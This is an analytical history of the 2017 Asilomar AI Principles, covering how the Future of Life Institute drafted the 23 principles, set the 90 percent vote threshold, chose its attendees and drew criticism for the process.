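# How the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles were drafted, voted on and signed

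## The conference and the 23 principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, an invitation-only conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast. The first principle concerns the goal of AI research, and the last concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

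The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the list as common ground. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says a key goal of the conference was to draw up principles acceptable to AI researchers, social scientists, business leaders and ordinary people. FLI's account of the drafting, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), is more guarded, saying the organisers wanted to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose co-founders spoke at the conference, announced the principles as "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars". These claims refer to groups of different sizes, but the vote behind them covered only the people at the conference. FLI reports that at least 90 percent of them supported every principle. The value of their agreement also depends partly on how much the principles commit anyone to.

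### FLI and its Puerto Rico conference

FLI was founded in 2014. Its founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the principles. In 2017 FLI had a core team of six, plus volunteers. It spent about $2 million that year, most of it on grants to 37 research teams studying how to keep AI beneficial. It also campaigned against nuclear weapons and against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

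The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) work on AI had taken shape at its first conference, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The conference aimed to identify promising research directions, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). FLI admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a speaker's words without permission. The meeting led to an open letter on beneficial AI and a list of research priorities. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Elon Musk had given $10 million for a worldwide research programme.

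In 2015 FLI organised a second open letter, against offensive autonomous weapons, with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. More than 20,000 people signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) places both letters after Puerto Rico and describes them as one step along a path that Asilomar continued. So FLI already had practice in turning a closed meeting of prominent people into a short, signed public text, and in 2017 it added a vote.

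### The 1975 precedent

Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* describes the venue as a deliberate echo of the 1975 meeting at which geneticists drew up guidelines for their own research. Quartz gives no source for this, but people close to FLI certainly had the precedent in mind. Katja Grace, who spoke at the 2017 workshop for grant recipients, had already written a report on the 1975 meeting, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. She asked what people preparing for the effects of AI could learn from the geneticists.

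The geneticists were worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford built a molecule containing DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus. The natural next step was to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but Berg stopped after another scientist raised concerns. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on a class of such experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

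The Asilomar meeting of 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*) had to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what terms. Blue and Hogan put the attendance at 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists; the National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists and 16 journalists. The attendees concluded that research should resume under strict guidelines. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, researchers had to build containment into the design of an experiment and match the containment's effectiveness to the estimated risk, and the conference classified experiments by the level of containment they needed. Grace records that James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, all Nobel laureates then or later, voted against the organisers' document.

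The scientists who wrote these rules would have to work under them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the meeting's organisers, noted in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the field had escaped restrictive national legislation. That outcome helps to explain the meeting's later reputation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. Critics and historians use the term "Asilomar model" for this approach, in which experts meet by invitation and write the rules for their own field.

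FLI met at the same place as the geneticists and also invited its participants, but it covered a much wider subject. The geneticists had kept to laboratory safety. Berg and Singer recall that the organisers deliberately left the ethical and legal issues of genetic engineering off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications still seemed remote. FLI's conference covered law, ethics, weapons and the distant future in two and a half days. It had no moratorium to lift, and no funding agency was waiting for the result.

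### The timetable and the organisers

The programme, which FLI's Ariel Conn published as *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), began on the evening of 3 January with a workshop for FLI's grant recipients. Over the next two days they presented work on value learning (getting a machine to infer what people want), verification, safe self-modification, control and governance. One panel debated whether recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable, would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

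The conference proper opened with a reception on Thursday 5 January. On Friday, after keynote talks, the main session covered the economy and automation. Saturday's morning session covered human-level AI, and the afternoon session, titled "Science or fiction?", covered superintelligence. Sunday morning was for law, policy and ethics, and people left after lunch. The Puerto Rico conference had covered the same four subjects in the same order. No session in the published programme is named after the principles. Small groups discussed them in the breakout sessions, which the organisers had scheduled for two hours after lunch on both Friday and Saturday.

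Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, thought the order of subjects was shrewd. His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes an afternoon on superintelligence placed between more respectable subjects, such as unemployment and biased algorithms, so that researchers worried about their reputations could tell friends they had come for those. He saw the conference as partly a coming-out party for AI safety research.

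Seven people formed the scientific organising committee:

- Erik Brynjolfsson, of MIT's business school
- Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft
- Peter Norvig, of Google
- Francesca Rossi, of the University of Padova and IBM
- Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley
- Bart Selman, of Cornell University
- Max Tegmark, of MIT and FLI

All seven had also served on the Puerto Rico committee. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, dropped out between the two meetings. The local organisers were mostly FLI founders and staff: Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Ariel Conn, Tucker Davey, Viktoriya Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry and Tegmark.

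### The text of the principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) arranges the 23 statements in three groups and gives each a short title.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research issues | 1 Research Goal; 2 Research Funding; 3 Science-Policy Link; 4 Research Culture; 5 Race Avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 6 Safety; 7 Failure Transparency; 8 Judicial Transparency; 9 Responsibility; 10 Value Alignment; 11 Human Values; 12 Personal Privacy; 13 Liberty and Privacy; 14 Shared Benefit; 15 Shared Prosperity; 16 Human Control; 17 Non-subversion; 18 AI Arms Race |
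| Longer-term issues | 19 Capability Caution; 20 Importance; 21 Risks; 22 Recursive Self-Improvement; 23 Common Good |

Under principle 1, the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Blue and Hogan find the contrast weak, since something undirected can still do good and something tightly controlled can do harm. The principle includes no test of what counts as beneficial and doesn't specify who would apply one. Under principle 5, teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This comes closer to conduct that an outsider could check, but the principle doesn't name any standards.

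Principle 2, on funding research into the beneficial use of AI, is the longest because it includes four sample questions. Three of them, on robust systems, prosperity through automation and updating the law, closely match questions the organisers used to introduce conference sessions. Probably the same people wrote both, and their phrasing changed little during the discussion.

The second group contains the most concrete statements. If an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, principle 8 requires a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit, a requirement a court could apply. Principle 12 sets out people's right to access, manage and control the data they generate, although Blue and Hogan note that this excludes data that others collect about them.

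Principle 10 is much harder to apply. Under it, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". In January 2017 nobody knew how to do this. Alexander reports that the leading idea at the conference was to have machines infer people's values from their behaviour, and that the obvious difficulty was that people often act against their values. Rossi, who signed the principles, wanted this one to also cover systems that work closely with a human who makes the final decision. As written, the principle sets a goal for research, but a designer could not use it as a specification.

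Principle 18 reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not specify who is responsible for avoiding one. It is also weaker than FLI's 2015 letter, which opposed offensive autonomous weapons themselves. A government could accept principle 18 and still field such weapons if it did not consider itself to be in an arms race. Walsh, commenting on the principle for FLI, thought that the race had already begun.

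The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected disagreement over the longer-term principles, and the wording of principle 19 reflects it: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. Signatories interpreted this differently in comments FLI collected. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the sentence but disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an imminent danger. He was far more worried about job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville drew nearly the opposite lesson, that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it. Both men signed, agreeing to be cautious about forecasts without settling their disagreement.

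Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and everyone should gain from it, not just a single country or company. The drafters didn't specify which ideals those are or who decides whether a project serves them, so hardly any developer would admit to violating the principle. They could have written something firmer. In 2025 FLI published a statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and a reader can tell whether a company is complying with that.

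The principles are mildly worded. Nineteen rely on the word "should". "Must" appears in three, on privacy and liberty (13), catastrophic risks (21) and self-improving systems (22), and principle 9 describes designers as stakeholders with a responsibility. Alexander, who attended the discussion of the drafts, called most of them "generic platitudes". That description is too harsh for principles 8 and 12 but fair for principle 14, under which AI should benefit as many people as possible. A principle that general can easily win a large majority without revealing much about its supporters' views.

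### A list that binds nobody

The principles are not legally binding, even on those who sign them. The text consists of a two-sentence preamble, the 23 statements and an invitation to add one's name. It sets up no body to monitor compliance, no penalty for ignoring a principle and no procedure for revising one. In FLI's January 2017 newsletter, the organisers said they hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

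Tegmark nevertheless wrote in the 2017 annual report that the principles had "real teeth" because of their subject matter. The open letter from Puerto Rico had referred only vaguely to keeping AI beneficial, whereas leading researchers had now signed principles that explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects). This was a real change in what prominent people in the field were willing to sign, but it gave nobody the means to hold them to the principles. A laboratory that ignores them risks some embarrassment at most, whereas ignoring the recombinant DNA guidelines after 1976 put a laboratory's federal funding at risk.

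Governments have since praised the principles without making them binding. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records an endorsement by the California legislature. A further resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), would express lawmakers' support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but it would not bind developers either.

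## From a long list to a vote: how the principles were chosen

Nobody can enforce the Asilomar AI Principles, so any authority they have comes from how they were chosen. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI, describes that process most fully. Tegmark was one of the organisers, so he is hardly neutral, but he includes several details that FLI's own page omits, some of them unflattering to the principles.

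FLI's page needs some care as a source because FLI has evidently rewritten it, though the steps it lists still match Tegmark's. The page is dated 18 January 2017 but calls the principles "one of the most influential sets of governance principles", which nobody could have known ten days after the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also quotes lines from the original post that are no longer on the page, including one about "a palpable sense of shared mission".

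### From published reports to a draft list

Stanford University, the White House, the IEEE (the engineers' professional organisation) and dozens of other bodies had recently published long reports on AI. As a first step, Lucas Perry of FLI read every document the team had found and extracted the opinions in it. FLI then grouped similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic phrasing and produced a single list of short principles. Anthony Aguirre started this second stage, and the team finished it over a series of long conference calls.

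According to Tegmark, the list also included unpublished opinions from talks and elsewhere that the team considered influential. He doesn't identify the people or the opinions. Attendees could later amend the list and add to it, but they started from what a few people at FLI had thought worth including.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought this merging of earlier lists was the main merit of the exercise. Asked why he had signed, he said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals instead of putting out another rival set. The comparison is a little generous. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, and researchers normally state which studies they include and how they weigh them, but Tegmark describes no such rules.

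The merged list still contained contradictions and many ambiguities. In the month before the conference, FLI sent it to the participants and asked for opinions, better wording and new principles. The IEEE published its report on 13 December 2016 and the conference opened on 5 January, so FLI had only about three weeks, over Christmas, to take that report into account. FLI describes this first survey as extensive and the resulting list as significantly revised. Neither account reproduces the earlier drafts, so an outsider cannot trace a given principle back to a published report, to FLI or to an attendee.

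### The breakout groups

The breakout groups at Asilomar had at most four hours, so a group that worked through 23 principles would have had about ten minutes for each. Tegmark recalls that people discussed the principles that interested them most. That was sensible, but it meant that the people who cared about a principle did most of the work on it, while those with doubts may have been discussing a different one. The groups came back with detailed changes, several new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.

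Scott Alexander, who thought most of the drafts were platitudes, wrote the only detailed description of the discussions at the tables. His post on Slate Star Codex compares the scene to a sensory deprivation tank, where a mind with too little to work on starts to hallucinate. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table, explained the moral idea behind each proposal and led the group to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". Alexander relied on friends for accounts of the other tables, where some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotional about it. His girlfriend told him that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

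Alexander is the only source for the eye-rolling. There is better evidence for the disputes, since Tegmark also remembers thorny and at times contentious discussions, and Gizmodo reported the same shortly after the conference. If Alexander's contrast is right, how much the people at a table agreed depended partly on who was running it.

Lin explained the difficulty differently. He told Gizmodo that the attendees were setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity", and he told Conn in an interview that "there is no AI community", only programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others grouped together. Anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, without the training and licences required of lawyers and teachers, so it is hard to say whom a professional code for AI would cover. FLI had set out to discern the AI community's shared vision, and although Lin doubted that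 such a community existed, he still thought the attempt worth making.

### The final survey and the 90 percent rule

Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark compiled what the groups had produced. FLI then ran a final survey of all attendees on each version of each principle. Max Tegmark writes that the level of agreement astonished the organisers, with some principles getting more than 97 percent support. This consensus, he writes, "allowed us to set a high bar" of 90 percent for the final list.

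On this account, the organisers chose the 90 percent threshold after seeing the results. If FLI had announced it beforehand, each of the 23 principles would have passed a test it could have failed. Instead, the organisers deleted every principle below 90 percent, which guaranteed at least that much support for each one left. With weaker results, they could have set the threshold at 80 percent and reported that.

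There is no sign that the organisers set the cutoff to suit themselves. It removed some popular principles at the last minute, including a few of Tegmark's favourites. He prints one of them, "Consciousness caution", which advised against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have, or need, consciousness or feelings. The drafters reworded it many times and finally replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it got 88 percent, close enough to the cutoff that an organiser could easily have bent the rule to keep it.

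Tegmark doesn't say how many principles failed, which would help show how widely the group agreed. If 23 out of 25 passed, that would suggest the group agreed on nearly everything put to it, whereas 23 out of 60 would suggest it agreed on only a selected part.

### What FLI has not published

FLI's account and Tegmark's also both omit the wording of the questions, the answer scale, the number of people who replied, the support for each of the 23 principles, and the texts that failed, apart from "Consciousness caution". FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, a page that collects its material on the subject, links to 14 articles and 15 interviews but to no survey results.

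The number of replies matters because FLI says that each principle had the support of at least 90 percent of "the conference participants". If 156 people attended and 120 of them filled in the survey, 90 percent of those who replied would be 108 people, or 69 percent of those present. The answer scale matters too. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), a later survey of experts about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), reports that 98 percent of respondents agreed with some of its statements, and it specifies that this combines people who agreed "somewhat" with people who agreed "strongly". It also reports that 51 of the 92 experts who received the survey replied. The Asilomar figures don't show whether weak agreement counted as support, or whether attendees could abstain.

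The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a later commissioned survey of American voters, gives this kind of detail: the sample size (1,004), the dates, the weighting and the margin of error (4.7 percent). Readers wouldn't expect a margin of error from a questionnaire at the end of a tiring conference, but a table showing the level of support for each of the 23 principles would have been enough.

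The conference had an informal confidentiality rule, which FLI called the "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement. Conn explains that FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, and Alexander mentions a policy against reporting who said what. This explains why there are no minutes or named objections, but not why the vote totals are missing, since they would have identified nobody. Tegmark barred journalists from the Puerto Rico conference because he thought the press had an incentive to dwell on divisions when FLI wanted to highlight common ground. FLI may have withheld the totals and rejected texts for the same reason, since close votes and rejections would have revealed divisions, but this is a guess.

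### From 23 votes to one list

Each principle passed separately, so 90 percent of attendees didn't necessarily accept the whole list. The published figures are compatible with almost any share of attendees having done so.

Suppose again that 156 people attended and all of them replied. Each principle then needed 141 supporters, so up to 15 people could reject it. If the same 15 people rejected all 23 principles, the other 141, or 90 percent, would accept the entire list. But if each principle had 15 objectors and they weren't always the same people, every attendee could have rejected at least one principle, because there would be 345 objections, more than two per attendee.

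The case of independent objections, where a person who rejects one principle is no more likely than anyone else to reject another, falls between these extremes. If a share *p* of attendees supports each principle, the share that accepts all 23 is then *p*^23. This is about 0.09 for *p* = 0.9 and about 0.5 for *p* = 0.97, the level that the most popular principles exceeded. If objections are instead spread as widely as possible, the share that accepts all 23 is 1 − 23(1 − *p*), or zero if that number is negative.

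| How the objections fall | Accept all 23 if each has 90% | Accept all 23 if each has 97% |
|---|---|---|
| The same people object every time | 90% | 97% |
| Objections are independent | 9% | 50% |
| Objections are spread as widely as possible | 0% | 31% |

These numbers are illustrations, and the real share was probably well above the figure for independent opinions, because opinions tend to cluster. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, for example, would probably have disliked several of the longer-term principles. Tegmark also writes that the 90 percent rule let most participants feel comfortable endorsing the full list on a sheet the organisers passed around. But people do sign lists that contain an item or two they dislike, so we can't infer the missing figures from the sheet.

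### Why a high bar favours broad wording

Under the 90 percent rule, 16 of the 156 attendees could block a principle. Under a simple majority rule, it would have taken 78. To pass a principle under the stricter rule, drafters have to remove whatever even a small minority objects to, which usually means removing detail.

The survey of competing versions also favored broader wording. Suppose one version of a principle asked AI developers to cooperate on safety, and another asked them to submit to outside inspection as part of that cooperation. Anyone who accepts the second should also accept the first, but some people will accept only the first. The broader version will therefore get at least as much support, and it may pass where the narrower one fails. Only people willing to vote against a sentence for being too weak could have corrected this. Alexander's description suggests that some were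 at the conference, but evidently too few to defeat principle 14, on shared benefit.

A low bar has the opposite effect. At a 2025 summit marking fifty years since the recombinant DNA conference, scientists and others drafted "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the organisers accepted an entreaty if at least 10 percent of attendees endorsed it, and 27 passed. Under that rule, an entreaty can pass even if most attendees would have refused it, so nobody can present the collection as their shared view.

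Broad wording can hide differences between people who support the same principle. Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with principle 19 because, as a scientist, he was against unjustified assumptions about anything, but he disliked what it seemed to imply about superhuman AI. How he voted in the survey is not public, but a yes from him would have counted the same as a yes from someone who feared superintelligence within ten years.

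The rejection of "Consciousness caution" suggests that some attendees did not vote on its literal wording. It opened with the same words as principle 19, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions", but its subject was machine consciousness. Weld's reason for agreeing with principle 19, that scientists shouldn't make strong assumptions, applies to both. Yet "Consciousness caution" failed, by three or four votes if all 156 people replied. Some attendees must have been reacting to what a statement about machine consciousness would seem to endorse. Similar reactions may also explain why people at the tables fought over sentences that Alexander found empty.

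In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt discussed the many lists of AI principles that organisations had published by then. He warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and normative disagreement, which comes back as soon as someone has to apply them. Doctors also rely on broad principles, but they share an aim, the patient's health, and have long-established professional norms for interpreting those principles. AI developers have neither, which is close to Lin's point about a field without an identity.

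Principle 21 says that efforts to reduce catastrophic risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact", and Lin told Conn that its meaning depends on how one defines "commensurate". He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a one in 100 million chance of happening. One way to measure its expected impact is to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. Someone who counts only the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 gets 75 deaths. Someone who also counts the people who would otherwise live in the future, and assumes there would be ten million billion of them, gets 100 million. The first person would spend very little on the risk and the second would make it a global priority, yet both could sincerely support principle 21. Lin feared that such large numbers would "break the math". He had a similar worry about "beneficial" in principle 1, because a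 technology that benefits most people often harms some.

Aguirre acknowledged that the wording was open. He told Gizmodo of the goal of beneficial intelligence, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", and he considered this a strength at such an early stage. He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools, not only about making them stronger and faster. This is a reasonable defence of a discussion paper. Engineers who disagree about what counts as a benefit can still get into the habit of asking, and a precise definition in 2017 might have driven many of them away. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the vote uncovered a shared vision, because people who interpret a sentence in many ways may agree on little beyond its wording.

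Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praise for peace and motherhood, but he defends their content by asking whether anyone holds the opposite of a given principle. This test works for principle 19, since people did say things like "Superintelligence is impossible!", which contradicts it, and for principle 21, which conflicts with the view that research on existential risk is a waste. It works much less well for principle 14, since hardly anyone would argue that AI should benefit as few people as possible. Blue and Hogan raise a related difficulty with principle 3, which calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Few people would ask for an unhealthy exchange, but there is a real dispute about whether policy-makers should be on harmonious terms with the industry they may have to regulate, and the word "healthy"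 doesn't address it.

A high bar for agreement makes vague wording likely but not inevitable. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, 98 percent of respondents agreed that AGI labs should commission third-party audits, test their models for dangerous capabilities and do red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. An outsider can check whether a lab does these things. The respondents were fewer and more specialised than the attendees at Asilomar in January 2017. They also had much more to be specific about, because by 2023 the field had had six more years to work out what safety might involve.

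## Who attended and who did not

The final survey measured agreement among the people FLI had invited, so what it shows about the wider AI community depends on the guest list. The caption to the group photo on Conn's conference page lists 82 people standing, 58 sitting and 16 "Not in photo". That makes 156 names, plus one person in the standing row marked only by a question mark.

FLI's list isn't quite complete. It omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk and sat on two panels, and Rao Kambhampati of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, who sat on the policy panel. Eric Horvitz, of the organising committee, is also missing, but he may not have come. The photo was taken on Friday morning, before the first breakout groups met, and some of the people in it may have left before the final survey. So 156 is only an estimate of how many people could vote, though probably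 a good one.

### Sorting the names

FLI and CSER give an affiliation or a role for 80 of the 156 people, mostly speakers and organisers. The table counts each of these 80 once. It puts people with two posts under an AI-safety or existential-risk organisation if either post was at one, and otherwise under a company if either post was at one.

| Group | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI-safety and existential-risk organisations | 22 | Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees, Nate Soares, FLI's nine local organisers |
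| AI researchers at universities and research institutes | 21 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Manuela Veloso |
| Companies, including OpenAI | 18 | Eric Schmidt (Google), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Sam Altman (OpenAI) |
| Other scholars | 13 | Jeffrey Sachs (economics), David Chalmers (philosophy), Ryan Calo (law) |
| Government and international bodies | 2 | Jason Matheny (IARPA, a US intelligence research agency), Irakli Beridze (UNICRI, a UN crime and justice institute) |
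| Campaign groups | 2 | Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch), Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union) |
| Professional bodies | 1 | Kay Firth-Butterfield (IEEE) |
| Funders not counted elsewhere | 1 | Alexander Tamas |

The number of attendees from companies could reasonably be put anywhere from 15 to 20, depending on how some of them are classified. Yann LeCun, Francesca Rossi and Kate Crawford each held both a company job and a university one. Viktoriya Krakovna and Jan Leike worked at DeepMind but also belonged to existential-risk organisations. OpenAI, with four people in the table, was still a non-profit. Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality and Owen Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project are borderline safety organisations.

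The other 76 people are harder to classify. They include Google's co-founder Larry Page, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Because the 80 are mostly speakers and organisers, the table describes the people on stage better than the audience.

About 16 objectors were enough to block a principle. Even in this partial count, the 18 company people, the 22 people from safety organisations and the 21 AI researchers were each a large enough group to do that on their own, while the four officials and campaigners were not. There is no sign that anyone voted as a bloc, but a drafter who wanted a principle to pass had much more reason to worry about an objection from the companies than about one from Human Rights Watch.

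The AI researchers were also unrepresentative of their field. Twenty-five people on the list gave talks as FLI grant winners at the workshop before the conference, including 13 of the 21 AI researchers in the table. People FLI had funded to work on beneficial AI were probably more likely than their colleagues to think the subject deserved a set of principles. But FLI also invited people who were not already convinced. Scott Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex mentions many prestigious researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence.

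### The sponsors

FLI thanks five sponsors: Alexander Tamas, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker) and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines (a research centre at MIT). Tamas, Musk and Tallinn all attended. Musk and Tallinn also sat on the nine-person panel about superintelligence, and Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, gave a talk before the panel. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Tomaso Poggio, who directed the MIT centre, are also on the list, although Conn gives no affiliation for either.

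Every sponsor had somebody at the conference, and several already cared about its subject. FLI doesn't publish how much they gave, and nothing in its account or Tegmark's suggests that sponsors had more say over the wording of the principles than other attendees.

### Mostly Americans and Europeans

The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as meetings of experts "from across the globe". Alexander's impression was that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans. Some had good connections in their own governments, but when they discussed how to prevent a race to build superintelligence, they realised they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He asked the readers of his blog for introductions.

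The affiliations support his claim. Of the 80 people in the table, only Ng, of Baidu, belonged to a Chinese organisation, and nobody belonged to a Russian, Indian, African or Latin American one. The near-absence of America's rivals matters more for the principle on avoiding an arms race, which needs their cooperation, than for the one on judicial transparency, because a single country can require its courts to explain decisions that rely on AI.

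The IEEE was running a wider process at the same time. It claimed "hundreds of participants over six continents" for its own ethical guidelines, according to Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*. They worry that a few large powers will set the ethical standards for AI everywhere, on the basis that might is right.

### The case for inviting developers

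Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI wanted many kinds of people to take part, but wanted to build on developers' knowledge because developers know best what AI systems can do and how they are likely to change. For example, it is hard to write a useful rule about recursive self-improvement without asking people who know how AI systems learn.

Patrick Lin also argued in his interview with Conn that engineers share moral responsibility for what their products do and can't hand all of it to lawyers and ethicists. He thought they were already making ethical choices without noticing, as with health apps that didn't track women's periods because the man programming them hadn't thought of it. That is a good reason for engineers to think about ethics, and at least as good a reason to bring in people who aren't engineers. Lin valued the mix of people at Asilomar for this reason and singled out Sachs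 and Romero as coming from outside the usual AI conversation. He also made a case for including the actor, since films shape how the public thinks about AI.

There may also be nobody else willing to govern scientists. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, an interview study, a biotechnology expert complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Another respondent thought self-government was the only option. But an AI expert in the study saw a tension between giving control to those with the expertise and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop".

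The tension between expertise and commercial interest was sharper in AI than in the precedents people usually cite. According to a 2024 commentary in Fortune, scientists should design the guardrails for AI, as they did for nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences and for genetic engineering in 1975, and businesses are among those who most need guardrails. But at Asilomar in 2017 it was difficult to tell the scientists from the businesses. Aguirre told Gizmodo that much of the real advance in AI had come from "powerhouses" such as Google, DeepMind, IBM and Facebook, so many of the people who knew most about the technology also had a commercial stake in it.

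FLI did invite people whose work is to restrain governments and companies, including Goose, Romero, Beridze and Crawford. Critics of the principles cite Crawford's later book, *Atlas of AI*, on the harm AI does. All four spoke on the Sunday morning, after the breakout groups had finished. They could join those groups like anyone else, but their talks came too late to influence the rewording.

### The missing public

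In February 2017, within weeks of the conference, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard objected that the public had been missing from the process and called for democratic testing of the principles. Stilgoe studies science policy at University College London, and Maynard studies risk and innovation at Arizona State University. Maynard had attended the conference himself, since FLI's caption for the group photo lists him in the sitting row.

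Stilgoe (2023) judged that the AI meeting had been more inclusive than the 1975 meeting of geneticists but had repeated some of its mistakes, producing "weak and speculative principles". Senator Ted Kennedy had called the geneticists' effort commendable but inadequate, because they were making public policy and "they were making it in private". FLI published its programme and many of the talks, which partly meets Kennedy's complaint, but the public had no part in choosing the topics or the wording of the principles.

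That November, Conn interviewed both critics on the FLI podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), asking why people disagree about technological risks and who should decide what to do. Nobody mentioned Asilomar, but much of the conversation applies to it. Stilgoe said that when scientists gather to assess risks, they typically frame them in ways that lead to technical solutions. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the answer is normally "more AI not less AI", delivered by engineers. Principle 10, on value alignment, fits that description because it covers how highly autonomous systems should be designed to behave but not whether anyone should build them.

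Maynard had met technologists who worried about where AI was heading but wanted to solve the problems without telling anybody, because they feared the public would hold up their research. Conn wasn't convinced that openness would have this effect. Maynard thought there was some risk, but less than researchers believed. He said that most people who hear about a new technology find it interesting and get on with their lives, and that genetically modified organisms were an unusual exception. He also thought it was better to find out early if people were going to object.

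The two critics, Maynard and Stilgoe, were more critical of FLI's priorities. Maynard saw no sense in spending millions on a hypothetical problem with superintelligence at the expense of nearer problems such as algorithmic bias, and Stilgoe agreed that the balance had shifted much too far towards speculative problems. When Musk came up, Conn said that his statements usually sounded more reasonable in context than in the press, and disclosed that Musk supported FLI. Stilgoe replied that the media were less of a problem than a culture of wanting to believe in simple technological solutions.

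Maynard mainly wanted developers to listen to more people, partly because companies that ignore the public run into resistance later. But Stilgoe wanted innovators to have less control over the direction of technology. FLI could have met Maynard's demand by inviting more people and consulting the public, but it couldn't have met Stilgoe's by holding a conference of any kind.

### Blue and Hogan's charges

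Blue and Hogan accuse FLI of using the conference to promote longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future, including from extinction, is a key moral priority), of restricting public engagement and of strengthening industry's control over AI governance.

Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number of people FLI lists. They describe the AI critic Meredith Whittaker as conspicuously absent, but FLI names her in its caption. They also complain that human-rights organisations stayed away or were not invited, and give the Distributed AI Research Institute as their example. That institute did not exist until 2021, and both Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union sent people. They write that the sessions dealt partly with ways to circumvent regulation, but the question FLI set for the law session was how to update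 legal systems and treaties.

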